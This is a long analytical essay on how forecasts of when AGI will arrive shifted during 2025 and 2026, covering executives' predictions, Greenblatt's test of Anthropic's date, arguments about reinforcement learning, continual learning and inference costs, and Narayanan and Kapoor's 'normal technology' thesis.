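In early 2025, the heads of several AI companies said that AGI was close. By late August, after the release of GPT-5, they were talking about it much less, though most had changed their tone more than their predicted dates. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described "a wholesale vibe shift toward pragmatism".

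The table gives their forecasts as calendar years, because someone who says "three to five years" every January is moving the date a year later each time.

| | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI probably by January 2029 (said in January 2025) | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (October 2025) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Powerful AI likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold (June 2026) |
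| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in 2028 to 2030 (early 2025) | AGI in 2029 to 2031 (June 2026), then late 2028 to late 2029 (October 2026) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AGI as soon as 2025 or 2026 | 2025 passed without AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | – | AI that learns as well as a person in 2030 to 2045 (late 2025) |

### Altman's new milestone

In January 2025, Altman wrote in a post on his blog, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview, according to Time, he called AGI "a very sloppy term".

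In August 2025, when CNBC asked whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer, Sam Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it in different ways. According to Newsio (2025), which republished the CNBC report, GPT-5 did not meet his own definition because it could not keep learning by itself.

Altman had been saying much the same for months, although this looked like a retreat because it followed a disappointing launch. In November 2024 he had called the yes-or-no question of whether something is AGI too coarse. In a conference talk before the launch, he said it mostly "doesn't matter" what AGI is (AI Magazine, 2025). He thought whether progress stayed smooth mattered far more than whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028.

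Altman did change what he was predicting. When asked on a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and gave a different goal, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI also wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026. March 2028 falls well within Trump's term, so Altman's date had not moved later. But the new milestone is narrower than AGI, because an AI researcher need not be able to do other jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

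OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September 2026, that it had built its automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

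OpenAI's published usage figures are more informative than the grade. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the staff had still worked more hours than the agents. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still chose what to research. OpenAI kept its March 2028 target and described the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", so it could meet the target without reaching what Greenblatt calls the full automation of AI research.

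Three days before that announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), which came from its president, Greg Brockman. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Altman's remarks about the singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control and understanding, are no easier to date. In July 2026 he claimed it had already come, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December. His dated statements are more useful. They include the March 2028 target and his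 statement in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" by the end of 2035.

### Hassabis, Legg and the longer forecasts

Hassabis has kept the same demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, but his dates have moved in both directions. Wiblin recalls that at the start of 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was three to five years away. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), covers his later forecasts. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he again said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years.

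The midpoint of Hassabis's range was therefore early 2029 at first, mid-2030 in June 2026 and spring 2029 in October. The October forecast attracted headlines such as Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, but it was close to the date he had given before the slowdown claims. He has also proposed testing for AGI by seeing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

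Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower bar. His "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He has predicted a date around 2028 since at least 2011, so his forecast has changed less than anyone else's here. Because their definitions differ, Hassabis and Legg could give dates a year or two apart even if they agreed completely about the technology.

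Musk's forecast has fared worse. He said AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026, and by December 2026 only a few weeks of that period remained. But "as soon as" gives only an earliest date, so a later arrival would still be consistent with what he said.

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence, gave a much longer range in late 2025. According to The Information, he expected AI that could learn new knowledge as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. That autumn, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, also argued that AGI would take longer. Because Sutskever's milestone is about how an AI learns, while the others' are mostly about what it can do, an AI that could do most jobs when it arrived but learned new ones slowly might meet Altman's or Legg's milestone years before it met his.

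Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, rejects the assumption behind the early dates. He has argued for years that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence on their own, because they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world to plan with. He still holds this view and has also disputed Amodei's warnings about jobs, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against the strongest versions of his argument. They are weaker evidence about physical work, because mathematics doesn't require a body and a computer can check the proofs.

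### How Greenblatt tested Anthropic's date

As far as Ryan Greenblatt knew in autumn 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI forecast. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, the company said it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". The term comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) and means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

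Greenblatt took up the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. To make it testable, he listed what such an AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with practically no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do practically all the remote scientific research work at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

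If AI clearly can't do these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Greenblatt thought the first was the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. The phrase "We expect" suggests a chance above 50%, but in the document it submitted, Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote, without qualification, that someone would build powerful AI before Trump left office. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic gave about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and pointed out that a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about such predictions half the time.

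Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to react if Anthropic was right, so he worked out what should happen before then. He started from *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches about this level in September 2027. AI progress in October 2025 seemed to match the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, those 27 months of progress had to fit into 17, so he compressed the scenario's schedule to about 60% of its length.

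| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of tasks that take an engineer an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research |
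| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, mainly because it would require much faster progress than the measured trend. The length of tasks AI can complete would have to grow tenfold between March and June 2026, doubling every four weeks. On METR's trend, AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and he guessed that it could manage only about half that length on real work inside a company.

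He considered several reasons why progress might break from the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Growth might be superexponential, but the acceleration would have to take hold almost completely within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade.

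He had more sympathy for a less formal argument. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do any software engineering on its own, and now it was fairly good at it, so in another 18 months it might be able to do all of it. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would be below 50%. METR compares AI with good engineers, but a company would need it to beat the best ones. The last few skills might also be the hardest to train. He thought powerful AI could come one to four years after automated engineering.

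He applied most of these arguments to OpenAI's March 2028 target too, although Pachocki had presented it as an internal goal and warned that the dates might be "quite wrong".

### The prediction in December 2026

Anthropic's forecast has not failed yet, and AI now meets part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which included proving unsolved mathematical theorems. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

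On the rest, AI is well behind the path in Greenblatt's table. If Greenblatt's conversion still holds, the multi-day tasks in METR's November results correspond to one or two days on a company's real work, a level the table gives for spring 2026. In the table, AI does all of the research engineering by December. OpenAI's figures from the summer are also far from that, since people stepped in on most of the longer tasks. The conversion was only a guess, and companies have better models than the ones they release, but neither is likely to account for a gap between days and many months.

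Greenblatt was also too cautious. He had expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 on the path, and METR's result is somewhat above the 16 hours he projected from the trend. Progress so far has been faster than he forecast, but much closer to his forecast than to Anthropic's.

Amodei has moved his date without drawing attention to the change. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer". That puts the same "country of geniuses in a datacenter" between mid-2027 and mid-2028, up to about a year later than Anthropic's original date. It is also close to what he said at the start of 2025, when, according to Wiblin, he thought powerful AI quite likely within two to three years.

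Anthropic has since made its early date for powerful AI harder to meet. On 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A model that starts pretraining in January will probably not be ready in early 2027, so to meet its date Anthropic would have to reach powerful AI by improving models it already has.

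### Marketing and inside knowledge

Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that AGI was a distraction "promoted by those that need to keep raising astonishing amounts of funding". Siegler called it a marketing term. In August 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Goldman almost the opposite. He said Altman was playing down AGI to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to discuss it privately with their investors. Both could be right about different audiences. But if talking AGI up and playing it down both count as marketing, nothing an executive says could count against the charge.

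Some of the executives' actions are hard to explain as hype alone. In January 2025, Altman tried to calm online rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). In September 2026, Amodei called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). Such a warning can also advertise the product by making it sound powerful to customers. Postponing a training run by at least six weeks is better evidence of sincerity, because it gives competitors time to catch up.

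OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how much the use of the term "AGI" can depend on money. Under their old agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as an AI able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without legal consequences because, as he noted, the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

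People who defend the executives' forecasts usually point out that executives see unreleased models. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of the public ones, its time horizon is about three times as long at METR's latest doubling time. Seeing such a model is a real advantage in predicting the next year. It helps much less in predicting whether the remaining obstacles will take two years or ten, because nobody can tell that from a model that has not overcome them. The executives' past forecasts show both the advantage and its limits.

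| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI might come in 2025 (Altman) | Late 2024 | It did not |
| AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output (Altman) | January 2025 | Agents became useful for coding, but most users found them too unreliable to leave alone |
| AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve (Amodei) | March 2025 | Greenblatt judged that the first part had not come true; in June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI wrote "most of the code" at major AI companies |
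| 2026 will likely bring AI that can work out novel insights (Altman) | Mid-2025 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved other open problems |

The last forecast, from Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, was a good one. OpenAI's Olympiad result came soon afterwards, so he may well have known how strong the company's unreleased models were at mathematics. He also said in the post that robots able to do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027, which will be a harder test because OpenAI has less of a lead in robotics.

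Amodei's forecast about code is the strongest evidence against the argument that company heads forecast better because of their inside knowledge. He was too early even though he was predicting only a few months ahead, about the activity his company knows best. Even an accurate forecast would have meant less than it seemed to, because AI can write much of a company's code without making its employees much faster. When AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, probably more than half, employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster, according to Redwood Research.

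Others with inside knowledge also gave later dates. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his own timeline during 2025 because reasoning models generalised so poorly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and had early access to OpenAI's models, thought the uncertainty too great for "any categorical declarations". If people who see the same models disagree by years, they must disagree mostly about what those models still lack.

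A change in an executive's forecast is more informative than the forecast itself, because a steady bias would affect both the old and new dates equally. Between June and October 2026, Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. He had no obvious new reason to exaggerate, so the change is some evidence that what he saw inside Google DeepMind in those months impressed him.

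## Autumn 2025: the arguments for longer timelines

In January 2026, Wiblin tried to explain why so many people had come to expect AGI later. He began with what reasoning models had failed to do, then turned to older worries that had become more prominent during 2025. Most of the arguments imply that AGI will take a few years longer than people had hoped, though a few imply that current methods will never produce it.

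### Training that did not carry over

AI companies had trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Many people hoped this would also make the models better at messier work, because training earlier models to follow instructions had made them helpful with almost anything users asked. The gains from reasoning training did not spread as widely. The new models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but Wiblin recalls that they couldn't suddenly book a flight or organise an event.

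The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a reason in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and gets feedback immediately. Even late in pretraining, each token provides about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was correct, and that feedback contains at most one bit. Ord guessed that tasks as long as METR's might require a million tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore provides a thousand to a million times less information for the same amount of computing.

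Ord's best guess was that a model can still become extremely good at the tasks it practises but that it learns much less about everything else. DeepMind had run into this problem years earlier, when training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another.

Wiblin overstates the point when he says reinforcement learning may be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining. Ord's figure is a ceiling on what a model could learn. Ord warned that a model may not absorb everything it reads, that partial credit could provide more than one bit of information, and that knowing whether you succeeded at a task is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

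Weak transfer between skills rules out one fast route to AGI. Companies have to train models for each kind of work separately, which is slower but can succeed. The argument therefore implies a delay of a few years, unless the list of skills to train is practically endless. Wiblin thought that if Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's other new agents proved able to work alone, it would be because Anthropic had trained them for it. In July 2026 he still counted the amount of transfer among the four biggest disagreements about AGI dates. AI companies may know how much transfer occurs from their own experiments, but they have not published the results.

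### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the list of skills is endless. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy his transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and said they lacked continual learning, the ability to improve with practice. A human editor who starts at the same level notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and is much better after six months.

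Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. A model can pick up a user's taste during a session, but it loses most of this when the session ends. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarises long sessions, and Patel found that it sometimes undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for the change.

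He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He would also bet at even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Someone from the *AI 2027* team replied that they disagreed only about the second date, which they put at the end of 2028. They expected progress to accelerate once AI could do the coding for AI research, so that an idea that had seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive within months. Greenblatt also replied, sharing Patel's rough date of 2032 for the start of "things going crazy" but not his reasons. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. In his view, AI was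 worse than people at judging its own work and needed many more examples, but it was improving in both respects. He thought it usually failed on software tasks because it was confused or a poor agent, and that better learning on the job would not have helped much.

Greenblatt also argued that AI might automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train a model, more than 3,000 times as many. With that much computation, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would almost immediately become far more capable than any person. If he is right, forecasters can't use progress in continual learning to predict when the first automated researchers will arrive.

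Patel took up this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), where he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also thought the companies' own spending undermined the case for short timelines. They were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this money was wasted if AI would soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI was not close if it wouldn't.

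The second half of his argument is weaker than the first. A company may train its models to use Excel because customers will pay for it next year, whatever it expects in 2030. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, before release. His better point was that most jobs also depend on knowledge found only in one workplace. He described a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a particular cell type. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for, but Patel argued that nobody will build a training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for her next small task.

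Patel expected companies to release an early version of continual learning in 2026 and to take another 5 to 10 years to bring it to human level. That implies human-level continual learning between about 2031 and 2036, close to the 2032 date he had given in June or a few years later. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate about 95% of knowledge work, within "the next decade or two". Although he argued that AGI would be delayed, he thought that AI that shared what it learned across billions of copies would then change the world faster than most people imagined.

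### Karpathy's decade and Sutton's objection

Andrej Karpathy made the forecast that got the most attention that autumn, in an interview that Patel published on 17 October as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Fortune (2025) called it a "sobering assessment" of the industry's progress. People had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy said "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He meant agents that you would hire in place of an employee or an intern. He said current ones were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and forgot what people told them.

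When Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the problems seemed difficult but solvable. He had watched about 15 years of predictions in the field, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". He offered no calculation, so the figure rests on his judgment.

Karpathy had just written nanochat, a complete small copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, and had found AI coding agents of little use. They did well on routine code with many examples online, but nanochat was unusual, and they kept trying to make it conventional. For example, when he wrote his own method for synchronizing eight processors, they kept suggesting the standard one. Patel noted that AI research also requires code nobody has written before, which makes an early explosion of AI-driven research less likely. Karpathy agreed that this was one reason his timelines were longer.

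This directly challenges the *AI 2027* team's reply to Patel, which relies on coding agents speeding up the search for whatever is missing. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) compared Karpathy's view with what Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had said over the summer. In June, Lifland gave a 15% to 20% chance of AGI by 2027, and in July, Jurkovic expected AI able to do over 95% of remote jobs in about four years. All three wrote before Karpathy's interview, so they were not responding to his argument. But Lifland's July median was only about two years earlier than Karpathy's estimate of a decade, and Lifland's own forecast had moved by more than that since the start of 2024.

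FutureSearch also repeated its doubt from April that companies would prioritize building AI for their own research. It thought only Anthropic was doing so, and that Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety. OpenAI was busy with shopping features and a video app, although its new target of building an automated AI researcher was evidence against FutureSearch's doubt.

Karpathy described himself as 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than people at an AI party in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with those who deny that AI is progressing. Ten years had become a long forecast. Wiblin cites an article by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, noting that even well-known sceptics such as Marcus and LeCun had come down from several decades to about ten years. Karpathy revised his low opinion of coding agents within two months, after he tried newer ones. This had been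 his most detailed complaint and was the first to become outdated, but his other complaints did not depend on it.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had raised a more basic objection on Patel's podcast, that large language models are a dead end. Patel summarised Sutton's position to Karpathy as being that animals have to make sense of the world from birth without labels or language, and that an AI should learn the same way, from what it sees and does.

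Karpathy replied that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has already built most of what it needs. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a starting point for further learning. Patel thought Sutton was still partly right, because evolution mostly gives animals a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself.

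If Sutton is right, better language models bring AGI no closer, and its date depends on an invention whose timing nobody can predict. A forecaster can give this view some probability without accepting it. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that current methods will fail and that nothing else will work for many decades. Her new median is the date by which she previously gave AGI a 62.5% chance of arriving, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Her median might move by only a few years, but she should now give a fifth of her probability to very late dates or to AGI never arriving.

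### The cost of thinking longer

Reasoning models improved partly because training taught them to reason better and partly because companies let them think for longer, an approach called inference scaling. A company pays for better training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

In October 2025, Ord estimated in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet he assumed it was built from. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points. The older model scored slightly below the line. He attributed that gap to better reasoning, because it is the difference between the two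 models' scores at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from answers up to 30 times as long.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

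These figures come from two models made by one company. They also measure the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, so they are weak evidence of how later reasoning models improved.

Two and a half weeks later, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, turned to the cost of further training. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. It had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see that each covered about a hundredfold increase in computing. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second line was half as steep, so matching a given gain takes twice as many factors of ten. If *I* is the increase in thinking that produces some gain and *R* is the increase in reinforcement learning that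 produces the same one, then

$$R \approx I^2$$

A hundredfold increase in thinking therefore improves performance as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later graph for o3 fitted this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then asked what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times as much pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that such a step is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. (This million is unrelated to the one in Ord's argument about information.)

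Companies had managed increases on this scale because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of the compute used for pretraining to 10%, total training compute rises by only about 9%. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From there, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute. Ord thought one more such increase was feasible, but that gains requiring little extra compute would then end and "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

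This implies slower progress more than an end to it, because Ord still expected gains from longer thinking. In January, Wiblin used Ord's work to argue that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027. He said that going from no thinking time to a minute had been feasible, but that the world did not have enough chips to go to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Some agents, he said, already cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. He was not very confident in this forecast, because companies had always found something else to scale when one method stopped producing gains.

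### What the replies changed

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models make use of longer answers, but argues that the extra cost does not last. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up, models learn to reason more briefly and chips improve. Wiblin himself had given a more extreme example, in which OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024 and $11 a question to do equally well a year later.

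Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord had estimated from a few points on a chart with unlabelled axes. In one experiment with much less computing power, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. If OpenAI could double its slope too, reinforcement learning would be as efficient as longer thinking, and the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Ord's estimate therefore depends too heavily on the slope to support a confident forecast.

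In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether METR's graph showed AI completing longer tasks only because people were spending much more on each one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a longer task also costs more when a person does it. If both costs grow tenfold, AI is as good a bargain as before. Spending on AI becomes a limit only if it grows faster than the human cost.

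Wiblin reports that when Redwood Research later measured AI's costs on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful attempt stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew longer. If a model fails half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, the figure is still only about 6%, plus the cost of finding the failures. In July 2026 Wiblin withdrew much of his January argument. He no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that Redwood's was one analysis of one set of tasks. The low cost also leaves room for a one-time further gain, since a company could let AI think 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person.

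Redwood's finding does not refute Ord's comparison of the two Claude models. Both models answered the same questions, so longer tasks do not explain why the newer one used more tokens. Ord may have been right about where the first gains came from, but the cost turned out to be too small to delay AGI by much. Outsiders still lack the data to settle his separate claim about diminishing returns to training.

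### Faster coding and slower research

Because coding is only part of AI research, the gain from automating it has a limit. If coding makes up a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, research as a whole becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 70% fits a *c* of 0.46. With that share, even free and instant code would make progress only 1.8 times as fast. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and they would presumably choose projects that need more code if code cost nothing, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

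Diminishing returns also slow research down, so a company whose AI writes 90% of its code may need that help just to keep up its old pace. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. According to Wiblin, accounting for this effect made the *AI 2027* team's dates one to two years later. Both problems mainly lengthen the period between automated coding and AGI, and could make takeoff slower, but neither is a reason to think that AI research can't be automated.

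A delay of a few years could become much longer if it lasts past about 2030. Patel wrote in June that the computing power used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that this could not continue beyond this decade because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply. Wiblin similarly called 2028 to 2032 a possible "make-or-break period", because AI would by then be using a huge share of the world's chips and a single model might cost a trillion dollars to train.

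For example, suppose computing power grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030, when a forecaster expects AGI, and by 50% a year afterwards. If AGI turns out to need 16 times as much computing power as she thought, the delay would be two years at the old rate but almost seven at the new one, which moves the date to late 2037. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, but anyone who expects AGI around 2030 should allow for a small setback causing a long delay.

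## AI as normal technology: the thesis and its renewed prominence

The forecasters who pushed back their AGI dates in 2025 were mostly arguing about when AI would be able to do people's work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that date matters much less than most people assume. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because learning to use a new technology well takes far longer than inventing it.

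### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with them. They also separate adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the wider process in which its use spreads while firms, habits and laws change to suit it. They later turned these distinctions into four stages. The table illustrates the stages with software, the example Narayanan (2026) used in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July conference keynote in Seoul.

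| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people |
| Applications | Coding agents | Errors are costly, and workers never write down much of what they know |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct agents | People take time to change how they work |
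| Adaptation | Perhaps separate software for every team | Firms, training and laws have to change |

Self-driving cars show why applications can lag behind methods. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which more driving provides data that improves the driving. But that loop took over two decades, because crashes can cause serious harm and so companies had to expand testing cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many important jobs to be more like driving than chess. They also think the loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even each company, which is similar to Patel's argument about skills that workers learn on the job.

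Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to notice. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

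Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The benefits appeared about 40 years later, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers who measured this estimated that AI use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first gives a 25% gain per hour of use. At that rate, even if AI use filled a third of working hours, productivity would rise by about 8%, or less than 1% a year over a decade. A sudden economic transformation would need a much larger gain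 per hour as well as more users.

### Power, control and dates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that debates about superintelligence wrongly focus on intelligence instead. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, mainly because they have better tools and more knowledge rather than better brains. On this view, a more capable AI does not automatically become more powerful, because people still decide what it may do. AI also makes people more powerful, as other tools do.

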